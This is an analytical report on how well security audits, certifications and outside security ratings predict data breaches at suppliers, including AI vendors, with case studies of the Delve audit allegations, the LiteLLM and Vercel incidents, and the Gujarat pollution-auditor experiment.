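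Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, reasons that managers buy an audit only when it is worth more to them than it costs, so the fee is a minimum estimate of its value. That value could come from sales rather than fewer breaches, because, as Schoenfeld points out, a company without a SOC audit may lose contracts. A supplier could sensibly pay $900,000 for a report that won it a large customer but did nothing for its security. Schoenfeld also notes that these audits don't guarantee against breaches and that audit firms typically can't be held liable when one occurs.

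The research on ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar gap. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* covers 111 public announcements of firms gaining the certificate. Share prices rose by a statistically significant amount beyond what market movements would explain. Investors evidently valued the certificate, but they may have been expecting new customers rather than fewer breaches.

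A student thesis by Pandey examines breaches more directly, comparing certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major incidents from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches, which may help a buyer decide which parts of a supplier's statement of applicability to read first. But because the sample is drawn from major breaches, it leaves out certified companies that had no breach, as PECB's list does.

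There is some evidence that certified organisations can lack basic protections. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) includes a survey of British organisations, including 53 with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, a simpler British certificate. Of these 53, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls, which cover areas such as firewalls and software updates. The sample is small and the answers were self-reported, but the result is plausible because a company applying for ISO/IEC 27001 decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

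Companies have to comply with PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, to process card payments, so a researcher can't easily find similar companies that handle cards without complying. A study would probably have to compare companies that pass their assessments comfortably with companies that struggle.

Butel (2023), in *Impact of organizational security certification on operational security*, reviewed research on the effectiveness of security standards, using search terms that included ISO, PCI and SOC. The findings Butel lists concern matters such as cost, staff time and auditors who check that a process exists but not how good it is. None compares breach rates. Butel was looking for ways certification might harm security, so the review isn't a balanced account of whether it helps. One harm that seems worth an insurer's attention is that preparing for an audit leaves technical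 staff less time to fix systems.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The most impressive figure in this field comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the British government launched in 2014. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and a certification body reviews it. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

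In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2024, Anne W reports that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it. The NCSC's previous figure, from 2022 claims, was 80% fewer claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister cited the 92% figure and said that the government could "now prove" the scheme works.

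The 92% figure is encouraging, but "prove" is too strong. The data come from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate, and neither the NCSC nor the minister gave the number of claims or said whether the insurer had adjusted for the size or type of organisation. There could be so few claims that a handful more or fewer would noticeably change the percentage. If 1% of uncertified policyholders claimed in a year, a 92% reduction would mean 8 claims for every 10,000 certified policyholders.

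The two groups may also have obtained their insurance differently. According to Pye Tait Consulting, the 80% figure compared certified organisations with others that had the same policy. Certified organisations get the cover at no extra cost, and some may forget they have it. Organisations that bought the policy know they are insured, and may have bought it because they expected trouble. Either difference would lead the uncertified group to make more claims even if the five controls did nothing. The true effect of the controls could still be large. An insurer that wants to rely on the figure could ask for the underlying claims data.

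Pye Tait Consulting evaluated the scheme for the government and chose not to measure breaches. It said that attacks on any one organisation are infrequent, that organisations are reluctant to disclose them, and that the effect of one certificate is hard to separate from everything else a company does. Instead it surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This result measures only their confidence, and Pye Tait Consulting warned that organisations may be overconfident, since those that had never been certified reported similarly high levels of understanding.

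The minister also claimed in the speech that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The government may have had other evidence for this, but the evaluation it published the same day gives only weak support. In that evaluation, 8% of current and former certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to gauge.

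The best technical evidence for the scheme is an older study by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait Consulting cites. They found that the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities they examined, and that none were mitigated without the controls. This makes it quite believable that the controls prevent breaches when staff keep them running. The finding doesn't show how often certified organisations keep them running, and attackers can also get in without exploiting a vulnerability.

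Cyber Essentials is also limited to common, unsophisticated attacks, and Pye Tait Consulting notes that it does not address advanced, targeted ones. Someone trying to steal the weights of a leading model would probably use an advanced, targeted attack. The basic controls are much closer to the actual risk for a small software company that passes claim files to a larger supplier's model.

### South Korea's breached certificate holders

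South Korea's ISMS-P certificate covers the management of information security and personal data. In December 2025, the Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches, and that no company had ever lost its certificate. The report followed a breach at Coupang, a certified online retailer, that affected 33.7 million customers.

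The 10% figure can't be compared with the breach rate among similar companies without the certificate, because nobody supplied that rate. The period is also unclear. A rate of 10% in one year would be alarming, but 10% over six years would be less than 2% a year. A fair count would also separate breaches in the part of the business that the certificate covered from breaches elsewhere. SK Telecom's certificate, for example, covered only customer services such as its T World and T Membership sites.

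Korea's data protection rules also gave companies a financial reason to be certified. A company that broke the law but kept its certificate could have its fine reduced by up to half. SK Telecom didn't qualify because its certificate was too narrow. Coupang's covered its services as a whole, so it had a better chance of a reduction if it kept the certificate. Such a large reduction could attract companies that expect to be fined, which is the adverse selection that Edelman described.

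In another set of Korean figures, a rise in incidents is described as a rate. *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that an assemblyman whose party had moved from opposition to government blamed lighter inspections for a surge in hacking at companies with ISMS, a related security certificate. The article puts the "rate of security breaches" at certified companies above 75%, which reads as though three in four had been hacked, but its subheading makes clear that incidents had risen by 75%. An increase from 4 incidents to 7 would also be a 75% rise, and the number of certified companies may have grown.

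The government concluded that its certificates were too easy to keep. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes reforms announced in April 2026 that replace document reviews with on-site checks, live demonstrations and attempts to break into the company's systems. Regulators also get clear grounds to revoke a certificate if a company doesn't fix serious deficiencies in time. These changes address the weakness that Angst and colleagues found in hospitals, which could adopt a practice only on paper. The rules on monitoring and revocation were due to take effect in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the reforms have reduced breaches.

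### Size, detection and the missing breaches

Differences in company size alone can reverse the result of comparing breach rates between certified and uncertified organisations. Large companies hold more data and attract more attackers, and they are much more likely to be certified. In Britain, about 31% of businesses with 250 or more staff have Cyber Essentials, against 0.2% of those with fewer than ten, according to Pye Tait Consulting.

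In a hypothetical comparison of 1,000 certified companies with 1,000 uncertified ones, certification halves a company's yearly risk of a breach, from 10% to 5% for large companies and from 2% to 1% for small ones.

| | Large companies | Small companies | Breaches per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 900, of which 45 breached | 100, of which 1 breached | 46 |
| Without certificate | 100, of which 10 breached | 900, of which 18 breached | 28 |

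The certified group has far more breaches, although every company in it is safer than it would have been without the certificate. Comparing companies of similar size removes this problem, which is why studies like Kwon and Johnson's match hospitals before comparing them. Without such matching, a raw percentage like the Korean one is hard to interpret.

Researchers can also count only the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed:

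recorded rate = true rate × chance of noticing × chance of disclosing

Certified organisations may well be better at noticing breaches. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 64% of current and former Cyber Essentials holders agreed that the scheme made them better able to identify a common attack. If, in the earlier example of 1,000 vendors, those with an audit report noticed 90% of their breaches and the others noticed 45%, both groups would record breaches at 3.6% of vendors a year. The report would then appear to have no effect, even though it halved the risk.

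Differences in disclosure could bias the comparison either way. A certified company may have promised its customers that it will report incidents, which would raise its recorded rate. It might also protect its reputation by keeping quiet about a breach that no law obliges it to report, which would lower the rate. A buyer comparing two suppliers should therefore be slow to prefer the one with no recorded incidents, particularly if it is small and has nobody assigned to look for them.

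Self-selection is the hardest of these problems, because companies choose whether to be certified and the reasons for their choice also affect their risk. Careful companies may apply because it costs them little. Cyber Essentials holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway, and if they are right, some of the scheme's apparent benefit comes from the kind of company that joins. Companies that handle a lot of customer data apply because their customers insist, as Schoenfeld's results suggest, and those companies have more to lose. Other companies apply because they have something to hide. The first group makes certificates look more effective than they are and the other two make them look less effective, so researchers can't correct a raw comparison by guessing the direction of the error. Research on security ratings is less affected by self-selection,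 because rating companies such as BitSight can score a company that never asked for it.

South Korea may soon provide a better test. Under the reforms that Shin & Kim describe, ISMS-P becomes compulsory for companies that handle personal information on a large scale, with thresholds based on revenue and volume. The government aims for full implementation in 2027. Companies just above a threshold should be much like those just below it, except that only the first group must be certified. If researchers can get complete breach records for both groups, they could compare them without having to account for why a company applied. Serious breaches are rare, so they would probably need several years of data.

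## Do outside security ratings predict breaches?

Rating companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard don't need a supplier's cooperation, so an insurer can look up a security rating even for an AI supplier that has no audit report and won't answer a questionnaire. Researchers can also get ratings for companies with and without breaches, so they have been able to test ratings better than they have been able to test audit reports.

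### How a rating company scores a supplier

The rating company first works out which parts of the internet belong to the supplier. Every machine that faces the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to reach it, and the rating company compiles a list of the supplier's addresses. It then gathers evidence about each one. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019), which examined BitSight's ratings as a tool for stock investors, describes more than 120 outside sources and four classes of data:

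1. Compromised systems. An infected machine often sends spam or contacts a server that criminals control, and outsiders can record the address it does this from. This class has the most weight.
2. Diligence. Many servers announce which version of their software they run, so anyone who connects can tell whether the owner has installed the latest security fix. Outsiders can also find badly configured encryption and connections that the owner should have closed.
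3. User behaviour, mainly file sharing from the company's network.
4. Past data breaches, if there were any.

BitSight combines these into a weighted average between 250 and 900, where higher is better, and updates it daily. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations from a single year.

The list of addresses is a weak point. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) explains that there is no global directory of who uses which address, that companies don't have to update their entries in the regional registries, and that cloud providers often move addresses between customers. A rating company can therefore attribute someone else's machine to a supplier or miss one of the supplier's own.

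Mike Lloyd of the security firm RedSeal raised a more basic objection, comparing outside scoring to judging a building's fire risk from a photograph taken across the street (Krebs on Security, 2018). Krebs replied that a large company with long-standing public faults probably isn't looking closely at its internal security either. If so, ratings should predict breaches even when the visible faults don't cause them.

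### Early forecasts

Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, made one of the first large-scale attempts to predict breaches from outside data. They trained a program on internet scans and lists of addresses known for spam or phishing to tell organisations with publicly reported incidents from those without. The program caught about 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

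Because incidents are rare, most of the suppliers the program flags would not have one, which limits its value to a buyer. If 20 of 1,000 suppliers will have an incident next year, the program would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged suppliers, or 16%, would have an incident. The insurer would have good reason to question a flagged supplier, but not to assume a breach was coming.

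### Choi and Johnson's hospitals

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) tested BitSight's ratings on American hospitals. Hospitals suit this kind of study because they must report breaches of health information, and the government publishes those that affect more than 500 people.

Choi and Johnson identified 257 hospitals, out of about 4,800, that had a breach between 2014 and 2019. They matched these with 331 hospitals that had no breach but were similar in ownership, finances, number of beds and teaching status. This gave them 3,528 hospital-years of data (588 hospitals over six years). BitSight counts past breaches in its ratings, so a low rating can be the result of a breach as well as a sign of a future one. They therefore used the previous month's rating throughout, and for the year after a breach they substituted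 the rating from the month before the breach.

They found that each extra point went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach (P = 0.015). The odds are the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach, so a 5% chance means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Each point multiplies the odds by 0.994, and 100 points multiply them by

0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the odds fall by about 45%. A hospital with a 5% chance of a breach would have a chance of about 2.8% if its rating were 100 points higher. The estimate is imprecise, though. Working back from the P value, the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 66%.

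The 45% describes changes within a hospital over time. Choi and Johnson gave each hospital a fixed effect, a term that absorbs whatever stays the same about it, such as its ownership, so the model compares each hospital with itself in different years. A hospital that was never breached has no breach year to compare with its other years. In this type of model, the 331 matched controls therefore drop out, and the estimate comes from the 257 breached hospitals alone. It is reasonable evidence that a hospital is at more risk in years when its rating is unusually low for that hospital. The result applies more directly to an insurer that sees an existing supplier's rating fall than to one choosing between a supplier rated 650 and another rated 750.

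Choi and Johnson acknowledge that another change at a hospital, such as a change in a major piece of technology, could have affected both the rating and the risk. This possibility matters less to a buyer, who only needs the rating to be a useful warning, than to a hospital hoping to prevent breaches by raising its score.

The study's predicted probabilities of a breach are too unreliable for a buyer to use. For hospitals rated 400 or lower, the text puts the chance of a breach in a given year at 38% to 49%. But Choi and Johnson deliberately included every breached hospital they could, so 44% of the hospitals in their sample had a breach at some point in the six years, compared with about 5% of the 4,800 hospitals they drew the sample from. Most ratings were also between 600 and 780, so there is little data on hospitals near 400, and the 95% confidence interval there runs from 2.5% to 74%.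 The abstract gives a different range, 14% to 33%, which remains in the final journal version.

BitSight's article about the research, Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, calls it independent, which is mostly fair. BitSight supplied the ratings but did not fund the research. Johnson had been an early adviser to the company and held options in it, while Choi, who ran the statistics, had no connection to it.

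### Tests against insurance claims

Insurance records allow a comparison between companies, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, published in October 2022 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched BitSight's ratings to 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through the broker. The data covered almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021. An incident meant a malicious attack that led the company to notify its insurer or make a claim. The incident rate was 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents. Marsh McLennan used the rating from the start of each year, before that year's incidents.

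| BitSight rating | Likelihood of an incident, relative to 750 or above |
|---|---|
| 750 or above | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

These figures agree fairly well with the hospital study. Companies in the 500–650 band were about 2.9 times as likely to have an incident as those in the 700–750 band, and the midpoints of the two bands are 150 points apart. Choi and Johnson's estimate implies that a score 150 points lower would multiply the odds by about 2.5.

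Even so, most badly rated companies had no recorded incident. The top band had the lowest incident rate, so its rate was at most the 2.35% average, and the bottom band's was at most 4.8 times that average, or about 11%. Companies in the bottom band therefore had no recorded incident in at least 88 of every 100 company-years.

Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reported that BitSight released the results but that Marsh McLennan chose the method. BitSight had no access to the claims data. The study found that BitSight's overall rating was only the fifth-best signal, behind four of its components. The best was patching cadence, which measures how quickly a company fixes known vulnerabilities. The overall rating gave more weight to weaker signals, which BitSight planned to correct.

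Company size probably accounts for part of the pattern, and the published method doesn't mention adjusting for it. IHS Markit found that large companies tend to have lower ratings. In developed Europe, for example, companies worth more than $5 billion averaged 605, compared with 667 for those worth less than $1 billion. Large companies also make more cyber claims, so a low rating may partly reflect a company's size, which the insurer already knows.

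Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) did take size into account. The reinsurance broker compared BitSight's data on 62,000 companies with more than 1,000 claims. A company's revenue was the best predictor of a claim, followed by the number of IP addresses it had. When Gallagher Re's model used only outside scan data, the companies it ranked in the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as those in the best fifth. With revenue, industry and similar facts added, the ratio rose to 6.93.

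However, the model did poorly at distinguishing among the other 80%. Companies with excellent outside security didn't make materially fewer claims than those with good outside security. Marsh McLennan's bands also show little difference at the top. An insurer could therefore reasonably use a rating to screen out the worst suppliers, but it would have little reason to prefer a supplier rated 780 to one rated 720.

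Two details limit even this use. Gallagher Re built its own model from BitSight's component scores, so a buyer can't tell from the 3.17 how well the single published rating would do. Gallagher Re also sells tools based on this kind of data, although it was open about the data's weaknesses. One was that rating companies often give the same company very different scores, as Gallagher Re (2022) had already reported, so the insurer shouldn't compare one supplier's BitSight rating with another's SecurityScorecard score.

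The rating companies' own figures are harder to assess. BitSight calculates that companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. SecurityScorecard's *How security ratings drive actionable risk reduction from findings to resolution* puts the difference between its F and A grades at 13.8 times. The larger ratio doesn't show that SecurityScorecard's ratings are better, because the ratio depends on how extreme the two groups are. A rating company that gave an F only to the few worst cases could report a very large ratio even if its ratings did little to distinguish risk among the rest.

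### Newer methods and a problem with old results

Sarabi and colleagues tried to avoid having to match addresses to companies. Their program visits a company's website and records which technologies it uses, from payment tools to protection against automated traffic. It identified 55 on the website of the genetic testing company 23andMe. They trained a model to estimate the likelihood of an incident from these lists and describe it as highly accurate. Since the method needs only a website, it could cover millions of small companies that are difficult to rate from scans. But some of these technologies may predict incidents because large consumer businesses use them, so the model may again be partly measuring size. One of the three researchers works for a risk analytics company, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

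Older correlations may also weaken as more buyers use ratings, because suppliers then have a reason to fix whatever affects the score. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much a proposed fix would raise a company's rating. A supplier could use it to decide which serious problems to fix first, or to raise its score by fixing only what outsiders check. A security worker commenting on the Krebs article complained of spending a "stupid amount of time" on SecurityScorecard's findings while internal problems remained, though this is only one person's experience. The Marsh McLennan data end in 2021 and the hospital data in 2019, so neither study can show how well ratings work now that more companies manage their scores.

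Customers seem to be losing interest in the rating itself. A Forrester analyst who interviewed users of these services reported in *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) that they now care more about using the underlying data to reduce risk.

### What outsiders can see at an AI supplier

None of these studies covers AI suppliers separately. A rating company can examine a supplier's public website, its email settings and the servers that receive customers' requests, and may detect infected machines on its office network. These observations are relevant to two of the insurer's five claims, the ones about protecting customers' data and the supplier's own systems.

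Outside security ratings reveal very little about how well a supplier protects its model weights. A supplier would normally keep the weights in private storage that outsiders can't connect to, and a rating company can't tell how many employees are able to copy them. If an employee copied them, the supplier's public servers would look the same afterward. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) acknowledges that ratings of companies in general rely on public data that leave out much of a company's internal security.

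A security rating is not evidence for or against a supplier's claims about its model, because nothing the rating company measures depends on which model the supplier serves or what training data it used.

Even the rating of the visible systems may be misleading. A small company that sells a claims tool probably runs it on a cloud provider's machines, so a good score could simply mean that the rating company had few addresses to examine. A large supplier that runs software for its customers may instead get a score that is too low. IHS Markit noted that hosting companies and other service providers tend to get lower ratings because their customers' activity counts against them. If an AI supplier lets customers run their own programs on its servers, one customer's infected program might lower the supplier's score. The insurer should ask which addresses and findings produced the rating, then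 ask the supplier whether those machines are its own and whether any of them handle claim files.

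## Why do clean audit reports precede breaches?

Unlike a rating company, an auditor can look inside a supplier, but suppliers with clean audit reports still suffer breaches. The two main explanations are that the auditor did poor work and the controls never operated as the report described, or that the audit was sound but the attacker came in through something it didn't cover.

The insurer needs to know which it was, because a better auditor would help with the first problem, but a more careful audit of the same systems would not help with the second.

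### The allegations against Delve

The most serious recent allegations of poor auditing concern Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Founded in 2023, it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve collects a client's evidence and passes it to an accountant who can sign a SOC 2 opinion, which Delve can't do because it isn't an accounting firm.

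In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who had worked for a Delve client, accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. DeepDelver (2026) based much of the case in *Delve* on client reports linked from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open until December 2025. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the client had described its system or signed anything.

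Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and DeepDelver found that all 259 listed the same four controls as impossible to test. One was the deletion of a departing customer's data, which could not be tested in any of them because no customer had left. All 259 were also missing the same verb from the same conclusion.

The shared sentence about device scanning is weak evidence, because companies with similar controls can reasonably describe them in similar words. The test results are harder to explain, since they are supposed to be facts about each company. If each of the 259 companies had a 5% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about one in 600,000.

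Delve denies the accusation. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it gives customers a draft report to edit, based on auditors' templates, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told customers in December that the spreadsheet linked to drafts.

This is the main point in Delve's favour. If the auditors later replaced the stock conclusions with their own, the leaked files show a careless template and not necessarily a fake audit. It would still be strange for a draft to contain the result of a test that nobody had done. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would settle the question, but no independent body seems to have published such a comparison.

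DeepDelver isn't a neutral witness either. The writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to a prospective customer. That involvement makes the insider account more believable, but it also gives the writer a reason to blame Delve.

Delve's position softened within weeks. Kaushik wrote in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, that the company had grown fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. It also removed some audit firms from its network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik also blamed a coordinated cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences. That may be true, but stolen documents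 can be genuine, so it doesn't settle whether the audits were real. The changes suggest that something was wrong with how Delve dealt with auditors, but they are far from an admission that it faked reports.

### The legal position

In April 2026, two plaintiffs sued Delve, Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM in a Texas federal court. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). DeepDelver counted the same number of SOC 2 reports, so the plaintiffs probably relied on the same leak, and their suit shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

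As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a ruling, criminal charge or settlement involving Delve, so the claim that it faked audits remains an allegation. It is established that the documents leaked and that Delve apologised and offered re-audits. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped it from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

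An insurer whose supplier got its audit report through Delve should probably treat the supplier as having no report until a re-audit is finished. The supplier may still be secure. Scape, a Delve customer, reasonably points out in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist whether or not Delve verified them properly, but until the re-audit an insurer has only the supplier's word for that.

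In DeepDelver's story, several large customers ticked a box without ever opening the writer's report. Others asked for documents to prove what it claimed. The company had told customers that it had been through a penetration test when it had run only an automated scan, so it couldn't answer them honestly, and it lost several deals. An insurer can ask for the same documents at almost no cost.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

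LiteLLM, a Delve customer whose software connects applications to more than 100 AI models, had a serious security incident days after the allegations appeared. TechInformed reported that on 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the software, designed to collect passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, people were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that average rate, there would be nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

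Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

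LiteLLM had advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 on its website, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the compliance work. Mercor was not a Delve customer. After the incident, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification using Delve's competitor Vanta and independent auditors.

LiteLLM said the breach began when attackers compromised another company's security scanner, which LiteLLM ran while building its software. It also named three weaknesses of its own that made the damage worse: a shared build environment, release credentials that stayed the same, and a setup that didn't fix which version of the scanner it used. LiteLLM didn't mention audits, so its explanation isn't evidence that a fake audit caused the breach.

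An honest auditor might have caught some of this, because SOC 2's criteria cover system access and vendor management. An auditor who asked what could publish a new LiteLLM release, and with which credentials, could have found a problem worth reporting. But the criteria are general, and a company could satisfy a sensible auditor without a rule about scanner versions.

Aqua Security, the scanner's maker, dated the malicious versions of its product to 19 March, five days before the attack on LiteLLM. An auditor visiting in February would have found a company running a well-known security scanner and would probably have counted that in its favour.

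The audit may not have covered the affected package. LiteLLM said that its hosted cloud service was not affected. If management had defined the audited system as that service, the audit could have excluded the downloadable package and anyone who used only that package. An honest audit of LiteLLM would probably have limited the damage at best.

An honest audit of Mercor might have done more. The plaintiff in one of the class actions alleges that Mercor had no multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password), didn't encrypt sensitive data and didn't watch for unusual activity. These claims are unproven, but if true, these are ordinary weaknesses that a SOC 2 auditor would look for, and fixing them could have made the stolen credentials less useful.

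### Context AI and Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, traced a breach to Context AI, an AI company that had also used Delve. A Vercel employee had used Context AI's product, and the intruder got from Context AI into the employee's work account, then into some of Vercel's systems.

An honest audit of Context AI could have prevented the breach if the auditor had found the weakness the intruder used and Context AI had fixed it in time. Vercel could have used the audit to protect itself only if somebody had read it before the employee connected the product. Large companies often review suppliers when they sign a contract, but an employee can start using an AI product in a few minutes without a contract. The buyer then depends on its own controls, mainly on which outside products it lets staff connect to their work accounts. The same applies to an insurer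 whose claims handlers try new AI tools.

The two incidents do not show that Delve's customers were breached more often than other companies. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so two incidents would be unremarkable even if every audit had been excellent. Journalists also had a reason to look for Delve's name once the allegations were public, so they may have missed similar incidents at companies that used its competitors.

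### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that in October 2026 their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the two companies gave different accounts of how serious the incident was. Nobody has suggested that a fake audit played any part in it.

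Cathedral said its agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

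Anthropic's audit report and certificates cover its commercial products. Salary records and internal messages are part of running the company, so they were probably outside the scope. An auditor could have carefully tested the service that answers customers' requests, correctly reported no exceptions, and never examined the software that Cathedral's agents used to get in.

The customer details are less clear-cut because suppliers often keep the names and email addresses of a buyer's staff in sales or billing software, away from the system that processes requests. A buyer who reads that a supplier "protects customer data" might expect this to include those details. If Anthropic's account is right, an insurer using its models would not have lost any claim files, but it might have lost the contact details of the people who manage its account, which a fraudster could use to send them convincing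 messages.

A supplier can fairly reply that no audit could cover all the software in a large company, and that the scope should follow the most sensitive data. But attackers can sometimes get into a less sensitive system outside that scope and move from it to a more sensitive one. The insurer could ask whether any business system can reach the machines that hold claim files or weights, and when a penetration tester last tried it. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether listed controls worked, but doesn't try to break in.

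### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A supplier chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different firm next year. An auditor who reports serious exceptions therefore risks losing a client. TRUSTe had the same conflict of interest with its website seals. But auditors also have reasons to report exceptions, including professional rules on independence and their own reputation, and a careful firm will usually care more about those than about keeping one client.

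Software companies that refer clients to auditors can upset this balance. Suppose an audit firm earns $10,000 from each SOC 2 report. If it annoys a client it found on its own, it may lose $10,000 a year. If a software company sends it 200 clients a year and would stop after a few awkward findings, the firm could lose $2 million a year.

Linford & Company, an American audit firm, argued in a February 2026 letter to regulators that an auditor who depends on a platform for its business is in effect working for the platform. The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) reproduces the letter. Linford has an interest in saying this, because it competes with such auditors and advertises that it takes no referral fees, but the reasoning is sound. Its claim that box-ticking audits directly cause breaches at vendors with clean reports is weaker,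 because it gives no figures and the incidents at LiteLLM and Anthropic show that a breach can have other causes.

Other specialists had already noticed the same pattern. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described software vendors that had built up networks of accounting firms, many of them small. It quoted a director at the audit firm Schellman who said that any five reports from some providers were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman also competes with cheap auditors, but the complaint came before DeepDelver's article and wasn't about one named company, which suggests that the problem is wider than Delve.

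The software can improve audits by pulling records straight from a client's systems, so that nobody has to gather dozens of screenshots. In principle, an auditor could use it to check the accounts of every employee who left during the year instead of a sample of 25. The risk comes when the same company supplies the evidence, promises the client a quick result and chooses the auditor.

A low price is a rough warning sign. DeepDelver's company saw Delve's best offer for SOC 2 fall from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration testers, they would earn $30 an hour.

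### An experiment with factory inspectors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effect of changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI supplier does. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

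The new system changed several things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

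Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. So the improvement came from the same people responding to different incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

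The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The average effect was modest. If emissions followed a bell curve, it would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

### Would it work for security audits?

Both cases involve the same basic conflict of interest, because the audited company hires the auditor and the people harmed by a false report have no say in the choice. The size of the effect may differ, since American accountants have licences and reputations to lose. Nobody has measured how often their SOC 2 conclusions are wrong, and the gap between 7% and 59% can't be used to estimate it.

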